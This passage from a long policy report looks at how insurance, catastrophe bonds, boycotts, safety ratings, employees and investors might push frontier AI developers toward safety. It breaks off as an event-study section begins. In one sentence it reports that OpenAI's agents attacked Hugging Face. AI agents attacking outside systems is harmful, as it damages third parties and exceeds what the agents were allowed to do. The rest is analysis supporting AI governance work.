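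These figures show that insurers charged enough in total, but not that customers became more secure, because an insurer can make money by raising prices and excluding the worst losses. Trout acknowledges that the totals are little help in judging whether insurers price each customer correctly, so Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case on pricing. Trout's point about conditions still holds, because requiring a safeguard can work even if the premium is crude. However, insurers can only require safeguards that somebody has already found.

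Frontier AI technology changes quickly and attracts criminals, as in cybersecurity, but insurers' customers would be few and large enough to justify a permanent team of inspectors, as in nuclear power. If those inspectors could tell a safe developer from a careless one, nuclear power would be the better guide to how insurance might affect AI safety. Researchers could test whether inspectors can do this by asking several teams to rate the same developers independently and then comparing the ratings with later incidents, including minor ones.

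### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most companies that use AI have insurance policies that were written for other risks. A general liability policy might pay if an AI product injures someone, and a policy for professional errors might pay if a chatbot gives a client false information. Trout reports that brokers in 2025 expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. When a policy's wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

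Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market was divided in September 2026 and that most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

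When some insurers exclude AI risks, others can sell cover for them. Trout reported in January 2026 that start-ups and a few specialist insurers were entering the market. The newcomers include Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Older firms such as Munich Re and Chubb also offer some cover. When Trout reviewed these products in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents that affect customers.

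Demand may be weak too. Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance firm CRC Specialty, thinks it may take real losses to persuade businesses to buy AI cover (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*). Businesses recognise the danger, but they still have to fit the cover into their insurance budgets.

Some people worry mainly that businesses without cover will use less AI. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) proposes four policy changes to build a strong AI insurance market. He wants insurance to be "an accelerator, not a brake" on adoption. This also serves safety when buyers trust a product more because an insurer has checked it. But a market could increase adoption by covering chatbot errors cheaply while excluding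 catastrophes.

Catastrophes are mostly uninsured. Existing policies almost always exclude war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on any one claim. Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe is therefore plausible. By Trout's figures, American property and liability insurers had about $1.1 trillion more than they expected to owe. A $300bn disaster would use up more than a quarter of that, and a $3 trillion disaster would exceed it, even if every insurer had agreed to share the loss.

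Several of the most active advocates of regulation by insurance also sell insurance. Trout works for AIUC, which his frequent co-authors Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani helped found. The company would probably benefit if the law made more firms buy cover. Their financial interest is a reason to check the argument, especially the claim that insurers can assess frontier models. In Trout's favour, his longer paper found little need for compulsory insurance against the everyday accidents that AIUC and similar companies cover.

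### Compulsory cover

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that AI developers should have to carry liability insurance, as car owners do in nearly every American state. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, and they want its ratings to be accurate. A private certifier that pays nothing after an accident lacks that motive.

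Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If many companies had to buy $100m of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude catastrophes and spend little time on each customer. He would require only the few leading developers to buy cover, each for at least about $2bn, against named catastrophes that the insurer could not exclude. He would also stop companies from buying this cover from their own subsidiaries, as Google and Microsoft otherwise could.

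Even $2bn of cover may be too little. If the developer with $5bn to lose caused a $10bn accident, the insurer would pay $2bn and the company would still lose everything. The safety measure would save the company's owners $50m, as before, plus $20m from a lower premium. That $70m is less than the measure's $80m cost, so the company would still decline to adopt it. The policy would have to cover more than $3bn for the premium alone to change that decision, though an insurer could also make the measure a condition of cover.

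The main objection is that insurers may refuse to sell such policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, or $18m to $30m for $300m of cover. He thinks the market would probably fail for cover much above $500m. The law would then stop AI development by accident, unless the government stepped in.

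*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover to deal with this. Developers would have to buy private insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back the insurers for the rarest and largest disasters. But government support can bring back moral hazard. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, and it collects charges for this cover only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that the programme has made insurers less careful than similar schemes in other rich countries have.

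### A mutual insurer owned by the developers

In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Kvist proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers insure one another. The mutual insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits rarely lead to an expert investigation of what went wrong.

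Mutual insurers have a good record. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist give the example of the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. It spread advice on preventing fires, improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick. Shipowners have insured one another through mutual clubs for about 170 years, and the clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

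Suppose five equal developers agree to split any damages, so that a $10bn accident at one of them costs each $2bn. The safety measure then saves the developer that takes it only $40m, half in damages and half in lost business, so a developer left alone would decline it. But the measure also saves the other four members a total of $80m, so they have good reason to insist on it. They know enough to judge whether it works, and they can raise the premium of a member that refuses.

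The main objection to a mutual is that its members are also competitors. When one developer delays a release, the others gain the $50m of revenue it loses, even if the delay prevents no accidents. They therefore have a motive to demand unnecessary tests, particularly from a new company. Or they could all agree to be lenient with one another. A mutual would need independent inspectors and protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. It would also struggle to cover a catastrophe, because five companies cannot spread the loss very widely and one disaster could drive away all their investors at once.

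Developers may not form a mutual without outside pressure. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would share responsibility for damages that the company at fault could not pay. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, and they might form a mutual to protect themselves, as many large American law firms have. Nuclear history suggests that this incentive might be too weak. Trout notes that nuclear operators became liable for one another's largest accidents in 1975 but did not create their mutual or an effective inspection system until after Three Mile Island. He proposes instead that the government threaten to make insurers create a pool like American Nuclear Insurers, which would charge developers more, if the developers fail to form a mutual.

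### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves the risk from insurers to investors. Investors hand over money at the start and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster occurs, they lose some or all of it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, used such bonds for earthquake cover in 2020.

For AI, a bond might work like this (the figures are invented):

1. Investors put $500m into a separate fund for three years. The fund keeps the money in safe government debt and passes on the interest.
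2. The developer pays the investors a further 6%, or $30m, each year for taking the risk.
3. The bond begins to pay out if the developer's AI causes more than $1bn of damage, and pays out in full at $2bn.
4. If an accident causes $1.4bn of damage, the fund releases 40% of the money. Victims receive $200m and investors get back $300m.
5. If there is no such accident, investors get back the full $500m, having earned $90m on top of the ordinary interest.

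The money is set aside from the start, so victims can collect it even if the developer goes bankrupt. Investors could also trade the bonds, and a fall in the price of one developer's bonds would be a public warning that investors thought its risk had increased.

However, the bond's size limits how much reason it gives the developer to be careful. If investors believed there was a 2% chance each year of losing everything, they would expect to lose $10m a year, and the other $20m of the payment would compensate them for uncertainty. A safety measure that halved the chance would lower the expected loss by only $5m a year, so the developer would not spend $80m on it.

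The main objection is that nobody has a good way to measure the trigger. An earthquake bond can rely on seismometers, which neither side controls. After an AI accident, investigators would have to decide which model was responsible and how much damage it did, probably using the developer's own records. Investors and victims could spend years in court over the answer, which would remove the bond's main advantage over a lawsuit.

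### Pricing disasters that have not happened

For years, the federal government has required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that it should do the same for the most severe AI risks. The government might, for example, describe a swarm of AI agents that shuts down a large cloud computing provider for a week. Each insurer would then estimate how likely that was and how much it would owe.

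Trout has evidence that such exercises can help. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5bn, and the price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare Airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold. Insurers began to model terrorism only afterwards. The pandemic is a better comparison, because some insurers had prepared for one. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through fairly well, while insurers that covered businesses against forced closure had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even when its probability is very uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they have not thought of.

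The main objection is that the answers would be guesses, and a precise-looking figure could make insurers seem to know more than they do. An insurer that sells no cover for AI catastrophes loses nothing if its estimate is wrong, so it might copy a competitor's figure or choose one that pleases the government. The exercise would still show which existing policies might require insurers to pay, and it would be much cheaper than the other three proposals. Insurers would have more reason to get the probabilities right if they also had to sell cover at the prices they named.

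## Do customers, staff and the press reward safer AI companies?

An insurer can pay a company's damages but can't easily restore customers' trust. The hypothetical developer expected to lose $2bn of business after an accident, half of the total it stood to lose when courts made it pay for 20% of the harm. A real company's loss would depend on how customers, staff and journalists react.

A company's reputation can reward safety only if outsiders see what the company did, can trace it to that company, care about it, and can go elsewhere. A lawyer who gets invented citations from a chatbot meets all these conditions and can switch to a competitor the same day. But if a developer skips a month of testing for a rare catastrophic failure, its customers will probably never find out.

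### A reputation that rivals share

When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, they may blame the whole industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one American chemical company could lower the share prices of others. This effect shrank after the industry set up a shared safety programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s.

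A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police each other. Suppose an accident at any one of five AI developers would cost each of them $1bn in lost business. A measure that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth $50m to the industry, but only $10m to the developer that pays for it. The other four would like to make that developer take the measure, though each is also tempted to free-ride.

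An industry might protect its reputation without becoming much safer. In an earlier study, King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved their environmental record more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme had no real penalties for members that ignored it, and the White House accord of September 2026 has none either.

Government restrictions have already spread from one AI developer to another. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials thought its abilities resembled those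 that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The officials were reacting to the models' abilities, but an accident could well have the same effect.

Customers create a weaker common interest, because a scandal at one company can be good for a competitor's business.

### Amodei's race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He calls this a race to the top, in which rivals copy a safer company's practices because those practices win it staff, customers or praise. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei describes how it works in hiring:

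1. Anthropic becomes known for some responsible practice.
2. A candidate with several job offers chooses Anthropic because of it.
3. Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down what decided them.
4. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He says the race works best when the safest company is also the leader, because a leader has more influence, but he acknowledges that a company that stays ahead to set an example also speeds up the whole field.

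The mechanism is plausible, since researchers understand safety practices better than most customers do and companies compete hard to hire them. But the evidence is Amodei's own recollection. He names no practice and no rival, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. He also has a strong reason to believe the theory, because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier models. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his worries come second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf's evidence is that Anthropic went ahead with plans to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei's policy proposals would all benefit the company.

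Safety frameworks are a partial test of the theory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic, as the theory predicts, but later adopters had other reasons. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to develop such frameworks, and several published fuller versions in 2026 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

The theory holds up less well for promises that are expensive to keep. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's example did not keep the others to their pledges, and OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause.

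A researcher could test Amodei's claim more directly by asking recruits across the industry which practice, if any, led them to choose their employer. If he is right, companies that lost recruits because they lacked a practice should adopt it sooner than companies that did not.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

In February 2026, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it lifted all limits on the military's use of Claude. The label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and stop government contractors from working with it. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI then took over a Pentagon deal worth up to $200m, and many users called for a boycott of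 ChatGPT.

The episode should have suited a consumer boycott very well. Two well-known companies had made opposite choices in public within days of each other, and anyone who disapproved of OpenAI's could download a rival app for free. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the market research firm Sensor Tower:

| Measure | Change |
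|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, February 28 | Up 295% on the day before |
| US daily users of ChatGPT, February 28 | Down 13% on the day before |
| US daily users of ChatGPT, March 1 | Down 5% on the day before, and 2% on the previous week |
| Worldwide daily users of ChatGPT, March 2 | Up 3% on the day before |
| US downloads of Claude, February 28 | Up 51% on the day before |

The 295% figure, which news reports often repeated, means that nearly four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day, not that a particular share of users left. The comparison with the previous week is more informative, because February 28 was a Saturday and people may use a work tool less at weekends. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart and on March 2 had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

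The campaign's own figures are hard to interpret. In March the organisers, QuitGPT, claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, that could mean cancelling a subscription, registering on the website or just sharing a message. In June the campaign's website put the number at 4 million, according to Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026). The same month, Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported that QuitGPT counted 700,000 people who had pledged to cancel.

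Even 4 million people would be only 0.4% of ChatGPT's users. According to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), the app passed a billion monthly users by June, up 62% in a year. During that year OpenAI faced the boycott and a growing number of lawsuits over users' deaths, which may have slowed ChatGPT's growth but did not reverse it.

ChatGPT lost ground to its competitors, but the decline began long before the boycott. Pearl reports that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell from more than half at the start of 2026 to 46.4% by May 31, compared with 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. On a different measure, ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had already dropped from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. ChatGPT also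 started showing advertisements early in 2026, which may have driven some users away.

These figures suggest that $2bn was a high guess for the hypothetical developer's lost revenue. If it has $20bn of yearly revenue and loses 2% of it for a year, in line with the weekly fall in ChatGPT's American users, it would lose $400m. The $30m safety measure would then save it 1% of $2.4bn, or $24m, so it would decline the measure even if it caused no delay. A disaster might drive away far more customers than a military contract did.

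### Were the boycotters worried about safety?

Some boycotters were worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but many also had political reasons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that social media users brought up a $25m donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump. QuitGPT's website called the contract "Trump's killer robot deal". Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) reports that by June the campaign's concerns had widened to OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Analysts at S&P Global (2026) thought it would be "a stretch" to conclude that consumers in general cared about AI ethics, though a visible group of users was paying attention.

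Downloads of Google's Gemini also suggest that users had mixed motives. Lee found that US downloads grew 9% at the height of the dispute, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%, although Google wasn't involved in the dispute. Some new users may just have wanted to leave OpenAI, and others may have become curious about chatbots because of the news.

The timing is the best reason to doubt that users were rewarding safety in general. Claude reached the top of the chart on February 28, four days after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. New users either had not heard about the change or did not mind it. They rewarded a public refusal that was easy to understand, and few could have judged a revised safety framework.

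*Pathways to AGI* interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be aligned. That is partly right, since Claude's US revenue from in-app subscriptions jumped 28% and then 25% on consecutive days. But the surge is evidence about one highly publicised refusal, and most safety measures attract no publicity.

The boycott influenced OpenAI, though it was too small to do much financial damage. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and promised additional safeguards against the surveillance of Americans. TechSpot judged that the safeguards left obvious loopholes. Still, a company may respond to criticism before it loses many customers, because it fears losing more or because its staff agree with the critics.

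### What paying customers and large buyers ask for

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. Of these, 20% said they would move to a competitor and 14.5% said they would give up AI tools entirely. The sample is small and the question hypothetical, but the answers suggest that a developer could lose many subscribers if its safety measures made its product noticeably more expensive.

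Business customers have more power than individuals because they can demand test results or write safety terms into a contract. Tomei and colleagues recommend four market mechanisms, including procurement, the process by which organisations choose suppliers. They cite research that found uncertainty about risk was a major barrier to businesses adopting AI. They also note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. An indemnity is a promise to pay the customer's costs if someone sues, which gives the provider a reason to prevent lawsuits.

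Some indirect evidence suggests that business buyers reward openness. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by university researchers, rates AI companies each year on how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave the three highest scores to IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses. These three averaged 78 out of 100, compared with about 40 for all 13 companies. Business customers may have asked for the information, but Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much each company values transparency. Amazon, which also focuses on businesses, scored near the middle.

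Buyers can also push against safety measures. The Pentagon, a very large customer, wanted fewer restrictions on Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Replacing a $200m contract would take more than 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. The supply chain label could cost Anthropic much more, because it threatened sales to every business that works with the government. Ordinary business customers dislike some safeguards too, which is why Anthropic promised to interrupt biological and medical questions less often.

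### Do safety ratings change conduct?

Ratings are meant to help customers, who cannot judge safety for themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it publishes the AI Safety Index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". For the July 2026 edition, its staff used public documents, news reports and a company survey to collect evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before release. Seven independent experts then graded each company from A (4 points) to F (0 points) in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades across six areas.

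The table compares the July 2026 scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the previous July. The last column gives the change in each company's score out of 100 on the Transparency Index. A dash means the company was missing from at least one of the editions.

| Company | Safety Index 2025 | Safety Index 2026 | Transparency Index, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
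| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | −5 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | −14 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | −6 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | −29 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 (D−) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 (D−) | – |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | – |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 (F) | – |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 (F) | −37 |

The seven companies in both editions of the Safety Index barely improved, gaining an average of 0.07 points, and the institute changed some indicators and reviewers between editions. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the results as a sign that the voluntary safety system is eroding. There is no comparable group of unrated companies, so nobody can tell whether standards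 would have fallen further without the ratings.

The Transparency Index has clearer evidence of an effect, though a temporary one. Its researchers score companies on 100 indicators, including where training data came from and how a company enforces its rules for users. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit reports, and every company they had rated the year before published something new. On average, companies disclosed new information relevant to 16.6 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 40 in 2025.

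Part of the fall came from a change in the criteria, as Stanford University (2025) points out. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training.

Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one. If so, a rating can discourage the worst conduct without making companies compete for the highest score. Consumers do not seem to choose AI products by their safety grades. TechSpot reports that Meta AI's monthly users grew 973% in a year and Claude's 640%, although Meta's safety grade was much lower than Anthropic's.

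Both ratings depend on disclosure. A company could score 100 on the Transparency Index by being completely open about a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves, and it does not grade their spending on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it. The institute also campaigns on AI policy. Two of its indicators reward companies for cooperating with its own work, one for answering its survey and the other for endorsing its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

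### When press coverage is worth the trouble

Journalists can report what companies don't disclose. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, like Han and colleagues' work on voluntary pledges, to study whether press coverage can make developers careful. In the model, developers choose whether to create safe or unsafe products, and users can pay a small cost to follow the news before deciding whether to adopt one. Safe development spreads only if the reporting is reliable enough and neither safety nor access to the news costs too much.

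A simple calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose reporters describe a company correctly with probability q, and a favourable report brings in extra business worth V. A careful company gets a favourable report with probability q, and a careless one gets it by mistake with probability 1 − q. The reward for being careful is therefore

**(2q − 1) × V**

If q is 50%, reporters are only guessing and there is no reward. If V is $200m, the reward covers an $80m safety measure only when reporters are right more than 70% of the time. Reporters are probably right more often than that about a public military contract, and much less often about whether a model hides its intentions.

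Users also have to pay attention to the news. When nearly every company is careful, checking it is a waste of time, so people stop, and a company can then be careless without losing them. Press coverage alone is therefore unlikely to remove careless companies altogether. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents a related model that adds regulators. Its "discerning" users trust AI products only if the regulators have done their job well. This gives regulators a reason to be effective, which makes developers more careful, provided that regulation does not cost too much.

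Many of the most important facts about an AI company's safety become public only if an employee reveals them. Staff can therefore affect the company's reputation through what they disclose, as well as by staying or leaving.

### The leverage of scarce researchers

Frontier developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and writes that its competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Suppose the hypothetical developer's safety measure again costs $80m and saves $40m, for a net loss of $40m. If replacing a leading researcher costs $10m, the developer should adopt the measure if doing so would prevent five of them from leaving. If replacing an entry-level employee costs $400,000, the measure would have to prevent more than 100 resignations.

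Employees have sometimes used this leverage successfully. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew its contract. But between 2024 and 2026, Google DeepMind was among the companies that gradually reversed earlier bans on military work, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A similar protest failed in February 2026. More than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they urged both companies to "stand together" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within about a day.

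Shares in the company make it expensive to leave. A researcher who receives $4m of stock over four years and resigns in protest after one year gives up $3m. The researcher bears the whole loss, while everyone benefits if the protest works, so each employee would rather let a colleague resign. Employees who hold shares also lose money when a delay hurts the company. Staff can also use their leverage against a board that wants to restrain management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless Altman returned.

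Confidentiality agreements can keep the public from learning why an employee left. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the news site Vox revealed it, so press coverage can change conduct when the facts are simple and embarrassing. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblower policy reasonable on paper, but faults the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

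### The July 2026 statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of rival developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the joint statement on competitive pressure mentioned earlier. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", that is, to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work can keep up.

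The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatures. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day and had reached 1,324 when the programmer Willison wrote about it in early August. Nolan reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan.

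The large number of senior signatories makes the statement strong evidence of concern inside the companies, but weak evidence of employee leverage. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories made no demands of their employers and did not threaten to resign. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to did not want a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also found disagreement among the signatories.

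The statement may matter more as a signal between companies. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company is careful only if it expects its rival to be careful too. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. He would like them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

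Of the first 1,134 people to sign the statement, 267 (nearly a quarter) did so anonymously, even though senior leaders at their companies had signed under their own names. Employees are likely to be even more cautious about criticism that their employers have not approved.

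## Do investors and company charters help or hinder safety?

Many employees who might resign over safety own shares in their company, so they have the same divided interest as outside investors. Shareholders lose money if an accident ruins the company, but they also lose money if a delay lets a rival take its customers. In the invented example, they bear both the $2bn of business lost after an accident and the $50m of revenue lost by waiting.

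### Why shareholders may accept too much risk

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, which can make a bad gamble attractive to them. Suppose a company worth $50bn can rush out a model that has a 90% chance of adding $20bn to its value and a 10% chance of causing $300bn of harm, which would bankrupt it. On average the shareholders gain $13bn (90% of $20bn, less 10% of $50bn), but if nobody else gains from the model, society loses an average of $12bn (90% of $20bn, less 10% of $300bn).

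An investor who plans to sell soon has less reason to pay for safety. Suppose a safety measure costs $80m and would save the developer $40m a year for five years. An investor who keeps the shares for all five years gains from it, but one who plans to sell after a year counts only the first $40m, unless the next buyer will pay more for a safer company. Buyers will do that only if they can tell that the company is safer.

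Investors can also make their money conditional on growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30bn of funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much room they leave for a delay. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42bn of Anthropic's debt notes instead of rent for computing equipment. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom also bought about $1bn of Anthropic's shares on November 20. Broadcom is now Anthropic's supplier, lender and part-owner, and would like Anthropic to use more chips.

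An accident may make it more expensive for a developer to raise money. A company worth $200bn can raise $20bn by selling a tenth of the company. If an accident halves its value, it has to sell a fifth to raise the same amount. Lenders can also write a penalty into a contract. Broadcom's notes normally carry 9% interest, but Rijo found that notes issued in what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On the full $42bn, the extra interest would be about $1.7bn a year. A lender could attach a similar penalty to a missed safety standard, though a lender that also sells equipment to the developer has little reason to slow it down.

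### Would investors who own the whole market want safer AI?

Some investors own a small part of almost every listed company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Writers on corporate governance call such investors universal owners, and argue that these investors should want companies to stop harming one another, because the damage one company causes lowers the value of their other holdings.

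Suppose $6bn of the harm from the hypothetical developer's $10bn accident would fall on other listed companies. A fund that owns 5% of the developer and nothing else would bear $4m of the safety measure's $80m cost and receive $2m of its $40m saving, so it would oppose the measure. A fund that owns 5% of every company would also own the rivals that gain the developer's $50m of lost revenue, so its share of the cost would be only $1.5m (5% of the remaining $30m). Its share of the prevented harm to other companies would be $3m (5% of 1% of $6bn), so it would support the measure even if courts would charge the developer nothing.

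This works less well when the whole industry slows down, because the lost revenue no longer goes to a rival. Suppose AI-related shares make up 35% of the fund and a general slowdown would cut their price by 2%. The fund would lose 0.7% of its value. To protect the fund against a disaster that would halve the value of everything it owns, the slowdown is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of that disaster by more than 1.4 percentage points. Smaller disasters would barely affect the fund. A loss of $100bn, the threshold for catastrophe in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, is less than 0.1% of a world stock market worth well over $100 trillion. Deaths and damaged elections may not affect the fund's value at all.

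The managers of these funds have even less reason to act. If a manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, preventing $3m of harm earns it $1,500 a year in fees, which would not pay for a day of expert advice on AI safety. The argument therefore gives universal owners a sound reason to support cheap precautions at one company, but a much weaker one to support a slowdown that would lower the price of their largest holdings.

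### How much shareholders' votes count

Shareholders of American companies can put resolutions to a vote, though directors can usually ignore the result. In early resolutions on AI, shareholders mostly asked for reports, and none of the following four would have delayed a model. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on misinformation from generative AI. Similar requests won about 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta in 2024. In December 2024, about 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on how it obtains data to train AI.

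Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote. Alphabet and Meta have dual-class stock, in which the founders' shares carry more votes than the public's. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's founders hold slightly more than half, so they can defeat a resolution even if every other shareholder supports it. If all shares voted, 17% support at Meta would be about 44% of the votes Zuckerberg does not control, and 18% at Alphabet would be about 37% of the votes its founders do not control. Outside investors at these two companies were therefore more worried than the published results suggest.

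More founders are keeping control of their companies through dual-class stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Big investors have fought the practice for years but keep buying the shares. Since 1980, dual-class technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns may explain why investors accept having so little say, but they don't prove that founder control improves performance, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand it.

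### Do share prices fall after an AI accident?

Investors who cannot win a vote can still sell. Economists measure how much an accident lowers a company's value with an event study, which separates the effect of the news from the movement of the market:

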